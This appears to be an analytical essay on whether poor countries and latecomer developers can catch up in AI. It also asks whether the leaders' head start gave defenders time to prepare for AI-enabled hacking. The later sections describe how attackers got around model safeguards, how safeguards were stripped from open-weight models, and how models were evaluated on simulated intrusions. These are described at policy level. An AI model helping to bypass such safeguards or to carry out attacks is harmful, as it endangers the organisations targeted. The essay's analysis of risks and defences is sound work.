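Each of these trials used a tool or lessons adapted to local conditions. Penda's developers instructed the model to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines, and the prompts in Edo followed the national curriculum and used familiar names and customs. Tools without such adaptation have often done badly.

Mousa describes a tuberculosis model that had passed tests elsewhere but missed about three-quarters of the abnormal X-rays when researchers tried it in a South African screening programme. One likely reason is that screening programmes X-ray many people who feel well, and their signs of disease can be fainter than those of hospital patients. A skin-disease app was roughly 70% accurate on its developers' own data, which came mostly from light-skinned people. When researchers tried it on dark skin in Uganda, its first five suggestions included the right diagnosis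 only 17% of the time, and never for fungal infections, the most common complaint in the sample.

The World Bank gives similar examples. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients was much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, where the patients had a different profile. An eye-screening tool for people with diabetes rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took, because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training images. In Nigeria, a tool recommended far too many laboratory tests because its medical norms were better suited to Los Angeles than Lagos.

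Some of these causes are much easier to fix than others. Better lamps or a more tolerant model might solve the eye-screening problem in weeks, and written instructions about which tests a clinic can offer might correct much of the excess testing. But a model can't recognise a disease that hardly appears in its training data until somebody collects and labels images of it. General-purpose models from 2025 scored under 20% on a new West African data set covering neglected diseases such as leprosy and yaws, according to Mousa.

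Checking a tool also takes expertise. A clinic that wants to know whether an AI reads X-rays correctly needs radiologists to say what the X-rays show. A few radiologists can check a tool that thousands of clinics use, and some could work from abroad, so a country needs far fewer than if they had to read every image, but it still needs some.

### Are the constraints somewhere else?

Mousa argues that poor countries stand to gain less from AI than rich ones, even when the tools work. They lack other things that AI needs to be useful. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and in a 2024 survey only 5% of doctors in Bangladesh kept patient records digitally. AI Consult reads digital records, so most doctors there could not use it as it stands. Firms also need managers who can act on advice. In an experiment in India, free consulting raised textile firms' productivity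 by 17%, but only slowly, and most firms never adopted freely available practices on their own.

Poor countries also have less office work for AI to speed up. About 57% of workers in low-income countries are in farming, compared with 3% in high-income ones. Often the main obstacle is a lack of money, markets or equipment rather than knowledge. Reviews of farm-advice programmes found that farmers learned more and often changed their methods, but their profits did not reliably rise, in many cases because they lacked credit or a market for the extra crops. About 90% of women with breast cancer in the United States survive for five years, compared with 40% in South Africa. AI can spot a tumour earlier, but earlier detection will not help much where drugs are unaffordable and radiotherapy machines are rare.

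A common reply is that a sufficiently useful technology will attract investment in whatever it needs. Mousa answers that electricity has been useful for 140 years and 600 million Africans still don't have it. That is a good answer for power stations, but it is weaker for phones, which spread well ahead of household electricity, and Rori needs little more than a phone and a slow connection. The argument about office work also looks overstated. The World Bank estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7% in high-income ones. The gap is much larger for jobs that AI could automate, which make up 4.5% of jobs in developing countries and 14.2% in high-income ones.

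Another reply is that AI help is worth more where experts are scarce, because a lone radiologist may serve a whole region. Mousa accepts that this matters for people's welfare but distinguishes welfare from economic growth, which seems right. If AI soon works without any human help, Mousa expects the profits to go to the owners of the systems, mostly in the United States and China, so a country could have good medical advice and still be poor.

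Toby Tremlett, in a comment on the article, asks whether nurses with AI could leapfrog general practitioners. The case of a Nairobi infant, reported in WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, gives some support to both sides. A clinical officer says AI Consult helped her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. But the child benefited because a specialist could confirm the diagnosis and start treatment, and he may still need surgery. Mousa's argument is strongest in cases like this, where advice is only the first step, and weakest in tutoring, where the explanation is most of what the pupil needs.

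### The World Bank's ladder

The World Bank advises countries to adopt existing AI tools, then tailor them to local conditions, and only later advance the frontier by developing their own AI. This is a new stage model, but a looser one than Rostow's because it doesn't claim that all countries will end up in the same place. In the Bank's view, every country needs the first two stages but only a few need the third. The order also makes financial sense, since a poor country would waste its money trying to compete with the largest American AI companies, which the Bank expects to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

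The lowest stage of AI adoption has prerequisites, and some of them have no good substitute. Voice calls can help people who can't read, which matters in sub-Saharan Africa, where 89% of ten-year-olds cannot understand a simple text. But voice calls would not have helped the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs, who received the advice and used it badly.

Tailoring AI to a country depends much less on earlier adoption than a ladder of stages suggests. Rori's developers built it for pupils in poorer countries before those pupils used it, and AI Consult followed Kenyan guidelines before the trial began. For people whose language the main models handle badly, tailoring has to come first, or there is nothing worth adopting. A country needs some people with experience of AI to do the tailoring, but not a whole population of users. Adoption and tailoring mostly overlap, as early users find faults that developers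 then fix.

Evidence is mixed on whether countries must climb the lower rungs to reach the top one. Malaysia spent decades assembling and manufacturing computer chips before a local company launched the country's first home-designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025, which fits the idea that countries learn by climbing. Yet the World Bank also counts as an advance InkubaLM, a model that a South African company trained from scratch in five African languages. Training such a model takes local text and a small skilled team, but competing with the leading laboratories takes enormous amounts of money, chips and electricity, and a country could climb both lower rungs without acquiring any of these.

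When asked whether developing countries could leapfrog into AI as Africa had into mobile money, World Bank president Ajay Banga said, "I'm not certain that is completely clear to me," as quoted in GovInsider's *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI*. He pointed to how much computing power and electricity "big AI" needs. The bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls AI a lifeline for developing economies and says they don't need large models or big data centres to benefit from it. Their views are compatible if Banga was talking about building AI and Gill about using it.

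The middle rung, tailoring existing models, also depends on decisions made outside the country. Local developers mostly start from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because they can't afford to train their own. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. A country can therefore have the electricity, skills and local data and still be unable to tailor a good model unless a developer elsewhere releases one.

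## How do latecomers catch up with the leading AI developers?

The best open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese companies, which were latecomers. Since early 2025, these companies have stayed within a few months of the leading American developers in general ability, without passing them. They can follow this closely partly because an AI ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year.

### Why old abilities get cheaper

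Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost of matching earlier AI performance to better chips and more efficient algorithms. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

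Falling costs have two effects. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer, including the leaders, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader spends $1 billion on each model, a latecomer spends $100 million, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls by two-thirds a year.

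| Year | Cost of matching the leader's year 0 model | What the leader's $1 billion buys, at year 0 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion |
| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion |
| 3 | $37 million | $27 billion |

The latecomer matches the leader's first model after about 2.1 years, but by then the leader has a better one. The lag is ln(R)/ln(g), where R is how many times more the leader spends and g is the factor by which each developer's effective computing power grows in a year. Here R is 10 and g is 3. If both developers also triple their spending every year, g is 9 and the lag falls to about one year. If only the leader does, the lag grows by half a year every year. Pilz and colleagues warn that leaders have raised their spending faster than others and may keep some of their efficiency gains secret.

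A latecomer catches up completely only if the leader reaches a performance ceiling. This happened with recognising handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and had almost no room left to improve.

Estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, show the same fall in the computation needed to train a language model to a given score. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, took about a fifth as much computation to train as the original GPT-4 and scored 20 points higher. But this fall can't explain how quickly followers have caught up recently. In January 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored within two points of GPT-5, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much computation as GPT-5. At the rate in the example,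 the computation needed would have fallen by only about 40% in that time. Epoch's figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but it would have to be nearly seven times too high for this fall alone to explain the difference. The followers were probably also learning from the leaders.

### Two theories of overtaking

Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued in *Catching up in technology* (1988) that to enter an industry, a latecomer needs capital, scientific knowledge, practical experience and suitable surroundings, such as suppliers and infrastructure. The amount of each changes as the technology ages. In a mature industry, a latecomer can buy machines that embody most of the knowledge, but it needs a great deal of capital and there is little growth left. In a new industry, plants are small, much of the knowledge is in universities, and nobody has much experience. Perez and Soete called these early periods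 windows of opportunity. The best opportunities come when a whole family of technologies replaces another, because the leaders' plants, skills and institutions are tied to the old one.

Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon explained in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993) why leaders might sensibly not switch to a new technology. In an invented example, workers in the leading country earn $20 an hour and, after long practice, make 10 units an hour with the old technology, so each unit costs $2. The new technology yields only 6 units an hour at first, or $3.33 a unit, so firms there keep the old one. In a poorer country, inexperienced workers earn $6 an hour and make 2 units an hour with the old technology, at $3 each. The new technology cuts that to $1, so firms there adopt it, improve with practice and eventually overtake the leader. The argument holds only if the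 wage gap is large, the new technology starts out worse than the old one but ends up much better, and experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one.

### How far behind the Chinese developers are

Analysts usually measure a latecomer's lag as the time since a leading model first reached the same test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this on a single index for releases since May 2024, counting only publicly available models. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the closed models when it came out in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days, only because a month had passed. On that date it scored 337, against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

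The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates larger lags. It calculates a model's chance of succeeding at a task as σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a probability, which is 50% when the two are equal. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the test results, then compares the abilities of models released at different times. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of about two months.

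| Model | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 months | yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3.1 months | Raschka |
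| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2.1 months | Raschka |

Much of the disagreement comes from the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on CAISI's three mathematics contests and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so those contests can hardly show a gap. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, but not to tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from May 2026, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that some of the private testers ran the open models through outside hosting services, whose faults may have lowered the scores. CAISI avoided that problem by running the models on its own servers, and it chose its tests before it saw the results.

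The best open models probably trail by two or three months on public tests and by perhaps twice as much on unseen ones. The lag in hacking ability is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The lag between open models and the leading models has not followed a steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open model, was 71 days behind in 2024. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The usefulness of the followers' models has changed more. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, while Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn the leaders their money.

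Perez and Soete's theory explains how Chinese developers entered the field. Z.ai, maker of the GLM models, was founded in 2019 and released its first language model in March 2021, when models were still fairly cheap to train and companies published most of their methods. Entry has become much more expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as the company's previous models. It also costs almost as much to run as its American rivals. Artificial Analysis (2026) put it at $0.94 per task, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

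Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon's theory fits AI badly, because American developers did not stay with an old technology. OpenAI introduced reasoning models before R1, and experience with earlier models carried over because developers make reasoning models by training ordinary ones further. The closest parallel to the theory's mechanism is the choice to publish weights. Companies that make their money by selling access to their models have good reason not to give the best ones away, while a latecomer has less to lose. Publishing weights has won latecomers users, but not the lead in ability. The models of Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on one AI marketplace within a year of their launch, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

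### Copying, reading, imitating and inventing

Followers can ask a leader's model a great many questions and train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale, and try to prevent it by hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic has also barred Chinese customers. In June 2026, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor pointed out that these defences had not widened the gap between leaders and followers, which he expects to stay short.

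Latecomers can use published methods without access to a leader's model. Kapoor argues that there is no secret recipe for training advanced AI, because the main techniques are well understood and outsiders can work out a laboratory's plans from its job advertisements. Followers can also learn from a leader's success that something is possible. Kapoor compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed after the first had done it. After OpenAI showed that a model could be trained to reason at length, DeepSeek knew that the effort was worthwhile and roughly what success looked like.

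Finally, followers make advances of their own. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains mainly to original changes in the model's architecture. One of them, a change to how each layer uses the results of earlier layers, gave the same performance with 20% less training computation, but a developer would need about ten savings of that size to make up an eleven-fold gap. Kapoor thinks that blocking distillation could even push Chinese laboratories to innovate more. He says they can also improve a finished model without a huge training run by training it further on particular tasks, giving it better tools or letting it compute for longer on each question.

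The opposing view is that the gap is short only because the leaders have allowed it. Anthropic has told US senators that advanced AI would not spread so widely if the government stopped distillation and enforced its limits on chip exports. The formula for the lag gives some support to the chip argument. If Chinese developers can't increase their computing power as fast as American ones, they should fall further behind each year, regardless of what they learn from the leaders.

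So far, the evidence is against the chip export limits having a large effect. DW (2026) reports that they steered Chinese firms towards open models built on "good enough" technology, and Gul notes that the food-delivery company Meituan trained a competitive model entirely on Chinese chips. Access to chips is evidently not enough to keep a developer near the front. No export rule limits Amazon's supply of chips, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026.

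Limits on copying were partly tested in the autumn of 2026. American companies tightened their defences, and no Chinese laboratory released a major flagship model for more than two months, until Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Chinese commentary on the launch, 佘 (2026), *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, presents the model as a direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend on distillation. The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in getting more training by trial and error (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so Moonshot had done much of the work before the defences were tightened. A Chinese flagship trained from scratch since then would be a better test. The evidence so far favours Kapoor, but a few years of compounding differences in computing power could still prove him wrong.

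### What China did not skip

China's developers did without the best chips and, in some cases, without the usual investors. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for research that a venture capital firm might have backed elsewhere, a substitute of the kind Gerschenkron described. These developers did have expertise. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, whose revenue has doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies that train their own models. Among them are Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, which had many engineers, data centres and paying customers before the current boom. When CAISI (2025) tested an earlier Kimi model, it remarked on the growing number of Chinese companies near the frontier. China already had the absorptive capability that Lee considers necessary for a leap.

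The United Arab Emirates tried to catch up by spending heavily. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, then among the most capable open-weight models. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon and recruited many of its researchers from abroad. It later turned to much smaller models, and in 2025 another Abu Dhabi institution based its K2 Think reasoning model on one of Alibaba's. Falcon suggests that a rich country can pay to develop a competitive model, though staying competitive takes new models every few months. It doesn't show whether a shortage of local engineers held the Emirates back or whether they chose to spend less.

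India has plenty of engineers and a huge software industry, but that industry mostly sells services to foreign clients. In 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national model and gave it subsidised access to about 4,000 chips. Sarvam's first model that year built on one from the French company Mistral. In 2026 it released models that it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of the size of Kimi K3. Sarvam has reached the top rung of the World Bank's ladder mainly to do better on the middle one. It concentrates on Indian languages, which the leading developers have served poorly, so it can succeed without matching Anthropic.

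### Has anyone overtaken the leaders?

Chinese developers have taken the lead in some tasks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the top American models at designing the visible parts of websites and apps, and Gul ranks Seedance, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, among the most capable video generators. Chinese developers have also passed individual American companies. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, at its launch in October 2026, ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one general index.

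No Chinese company has taken the overall lead. Even on the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Raschka adds that the leading laboratories may have reached any given score earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer than any public measure shows. Gul suggests that no single Chinese company may ever overtake the leaders overall, but that many may each pass them at something different. That would matter commercially, but it is not the kind of overtaking that Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon described.

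Anthropic, an American company, is the clearest case of a latecomer reaching the front. It began in 2021, after OpenAI had released GPT-3, and its model led Raschka's ranking in December 2026. Its founders brought experience from OpenAI, and it could buy the best chips, so although the company started late, it skipped few stages of development.

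## Does the leaders' head start leave time to prepare?

A lead of only a few months is a commercial problem for the leading AI developers. It also means that hospitals, banks and governments get only a few months' warning before criminals can use an ability that only one or two companies' models have today. In April 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner named this warning period the adaptation buffer. A year later Anthropic announced a model that was much better at hacking than its predecessors, and the following months were the first good test of Toner's idea.

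### Toner's case for using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists hack critical infrastructure or make a biological weapon, and that some will try. She rejects the conclusion that governments must keep such models out of most people's hands indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed doing this by tracking advanced chips, guarding models' weights and building in safeguards.

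Toner's objection depends on whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed capability. A frontier target covers the most capable models at any given time. Training them takes enormous numbers of chips, so a government can keep track of the few developers who do it. A fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice disable a power grid, whichever model has it. Reproducing an old ability gets cheaper every year, so a government enforcing a fixed limit would have to watch more and more people, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land had enough in the soil.

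Preventing misuse means keeping a fixed level of capability from spreading, so Toner expects a permanent ban to become more invasive and less effective over time. She would rather treat the delay as temporary and use it to prepare. This buffer runs from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability to when it is widely available. She suggests that developers lengthen it by forecasting abilities earlier, for example through trials of how much their models help people make biological weapons. They can also delay the spread a little, mainly by keeping new models private for a while.

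Governments and companies could use the time gained to teach infrastructure operators what to expect, build the new abilities into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. To guard against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner says she is no expert in either field and offers these as illustrations. She also warns that the buffers may be too short to prevent a catastrophe if several threats arrive within a few years. She doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control.

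### When is a buffer long enough?

Preparation succeeds only if it takes less time than the buffer lasts. For a single defender, such as a hospital or a software company, the condition is

S + P < A − W

W is the date of the warning and A is the date the ability becomes widely available, so the buffer lasts A − W. The defender waits for a time S before starting preparations, which take a time P. Both of Toner's proposals lengthen the buffer, since a better forecast makes W earlier and a slower spread makes A later.

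Suppose, with invented numbers, that the buffer is seven months and a software company needs two months to find and fix the flaws in its product. If the product updates itself, most home users have the fixes within another month, well inside the buffer. A water company that uses the same product but updates it once a year may not be safe until month 14. Delaying the spread by two months would extend the buffer to nine months, which is still too short for the water company. Persuading the company to update every six months would make it safe by month 8, which is too late for the original buffer but within the extended one.

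An earlier forecast gives the water company time to hire staff and replace old equipment, but it can't fully replace a delay, because nobody can search software for flaws with a model that doesn't exist yet. To do that, defenders need the new model before attackers get it, which Anthropic tried to arrange in 2026.

### Mythos and its rivals

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to about 40 organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software and in the open-source software that much of the internet relies on. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco among the partners. Anthropic gave participants $100 million in credits for the model and donated $4 million to open-source security.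 It said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Anthropic expected this head start to last six to eighteen months, until another company released a model with similar hacking ability. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that in about six months open-weight models would match the leaders at finding flaws. The think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, expected Chinese developers to reach the level of Mythos by November 2026 or sooner.

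OpenAI came close to matching Mythos' hacking ability within about a month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 and beat Mythos on a set of shorter tasks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

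That comparison somewhat overstated GPT-5.5's relative performance, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos. The newer version it tested in May succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and also completed a second network, which no model had done before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. OpenAI had clearly passed Mythos Preview by October, so even a full match came at or before the short end of Anthropic's forecast.

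OpenAI put strict limits on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave vetted defenders a version with fewer limits. On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Selling a model with safeguards only partly ends the buffer, because ordinary customers get the model but attackers have to get around the safeguards or find someone who will resell them access.

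Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, in June. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it as good as leading American models at finding flaws and investigating incidents. CAISI rated its hacking ability equal to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and so below that of Mythos.

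Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws. It launched the model on 14 August for selected security partners only, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and released the weights a few weeks later. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test, CyberGym, but Epoch AI had already judged that leading models were close to the maximum score. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165).

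An open-weight model reached the level of Mythos in the autumn. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot's model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the modestly better successor to Mythos that Anthropic had released in June.

| Date (2026) | Event | Months after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
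| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected defenders | 0 |
| Late April | GPT-5.5 comes close on AISI's tests | Under 1 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 goes on general sale with safeguards | 2 |
| Mid-June | GLM-5.2's weights come out, at about the level of February's best models | 2 |
| About early September | GLM-5.3's weights come out, slightly below GPT-5.5 | 5 |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights come out, level with Mythos 5 | 7 |

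IAPS was therefore right to the month, and Stamos was nearly right. Anthropic's forecast was the most optimistic of the three.

### How AISI measured the gap

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated from two kinds of tasks that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

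The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those suited to a technically minded novice to those for someone with ten years' experience. Each model attempted each task five times. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a model from five months earlier.

The second was a set of simulated networks, including the 32-step one, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models had ten attempts at that network, with a limit on how much text they could process. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model that came out seven months before it and was not among the best even then.

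AISI considers the networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were few of them. The networks also had no active defenders, and a model may have got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't follow a long plan. AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. In July, AISI could not tell whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos had made. Its December tests suggest that they did, and that the gap had "broadly held".

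Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months comes from its index, on which GLM-5.3 scored between the best closed models of March and April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores are based on only a few tests. The July and October estimates come from organisations that used different tests and models, so they don't establish that the gap widened.

The gap between the leaders' models and open ones can shrink in months while growing in ability. IAPS cites a UK government assessment that AI's hacking abilities now double every four months, instead of every eight. Taking the middle of each range, the gap was 8 months at the old pace, or one doubling, and is 5.5 months at the new pace, or about 1.4 doublings. On that estimate, the leaders' models went from twice to about 2.6 times as capable as the open ones at hacking. Defenders have more to prepare for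 and less time to do it, and faster AI progress doesn't speed up installing updates.

Open models are also cheaper for attackers to run. One full attempt at an AISI network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What defenders got done

Software makers found and fixed flaws unusually fast. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos and other leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. By October the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, were fixing more than a thousand flaws a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports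 this figure from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

It is unclear how much of this was due to Mythos. Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and Epoch AI could not separate the effect of a better model from that of more money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 flaws in open-source software in February. Defenders who took that as a warning and started preparing then had about nine months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, instead of seven.

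Installing the fixes was much slower. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed updates at least once a month and nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise. Some of their equipment is so old that its makers may no longer issue fixes. Glasswing seems to have left out the main makers of industrial control systems, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. It also offered much less to open-source maintainers than to large technology companies.

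Finding software flaws faster can make organisations less safe for a while if they don't also install fixes faster. Once a fix is public, attackers know the flaw exists and can target anyone who has not installed the fix. According to IAPS, the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. Later in 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to exploit Firefox flaws whose fixes had been published but not yet sent to users, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. The Record reports that the NCSC had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to install quickly.

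### The autumn attacks

In October, researchers disclosed so many serious flaws in widely used software that commentators began calling the month "Black October". On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that Britain faced a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. At that point the agency's experts had not seen exploitation increase as much as known flaws had.

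Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had combined automated security-testing tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Someone reportedly used one of these tools to break into the European Commission's systems in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the same tool.

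The attackers exploited only familiar kinds of weakness. The NCSC said the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker could not already get, and that standard good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Defenders can also detect the tools easily, at least until someone designs stealthier ones. Even so, an NCSC official expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

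Glasswing's partners had spent the spring looking for hidden flaws in major software, but the attackers in the autumn mostly used weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years. Organisations had been warned about those weaknesses long ago, and fixing them often takes little time. The problem was S in the inequality, and a few more months of buffer might have changed little for an organisation that had not started the work.

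The attacks also show that A is hard to date. Toner had worried that new techniques could suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking. The autumn's tools had something like this effect on cheap open models, so a model's full ability may become available only some time after its weights are released.

### Did the buffer work?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, thought the danger had been exaggerated. In early October he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new order of harm. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos. Its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed.

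By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" is the wrong word for anyone who had not expected a period of turbulence. He now expects an expensive and unavoidable change in how companies maintain software. In his favour, a flaw is only one of several things an attacker needs, so the number of flaws overstates the danger, and defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

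GLM-5.3's release is poor evidence of what would have happened if Mythos's weights had been released in April, though. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos for about five months and had fixed a great many flaws that were still unfixed in April. GLM-5.3 also scored below Mythos on Epoch AI's index. The quiet weeks after its release are much stronger evidence that the buffer worked than that it was unnecessary.

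Others thought the buffer was too short from the beginning. IAPS argued in the spring that defenders could not keep pace with attackers, who have stronger incentives to automate, and that the last step of defence, installing fixes on millions of machines, was already failing. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to act and warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months". *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) went further and argued that open models had already made it pointless to debate restricting Mythos. That was premature, since no open model matched Mythos until the autumn, and software makers made good use of the time before then.

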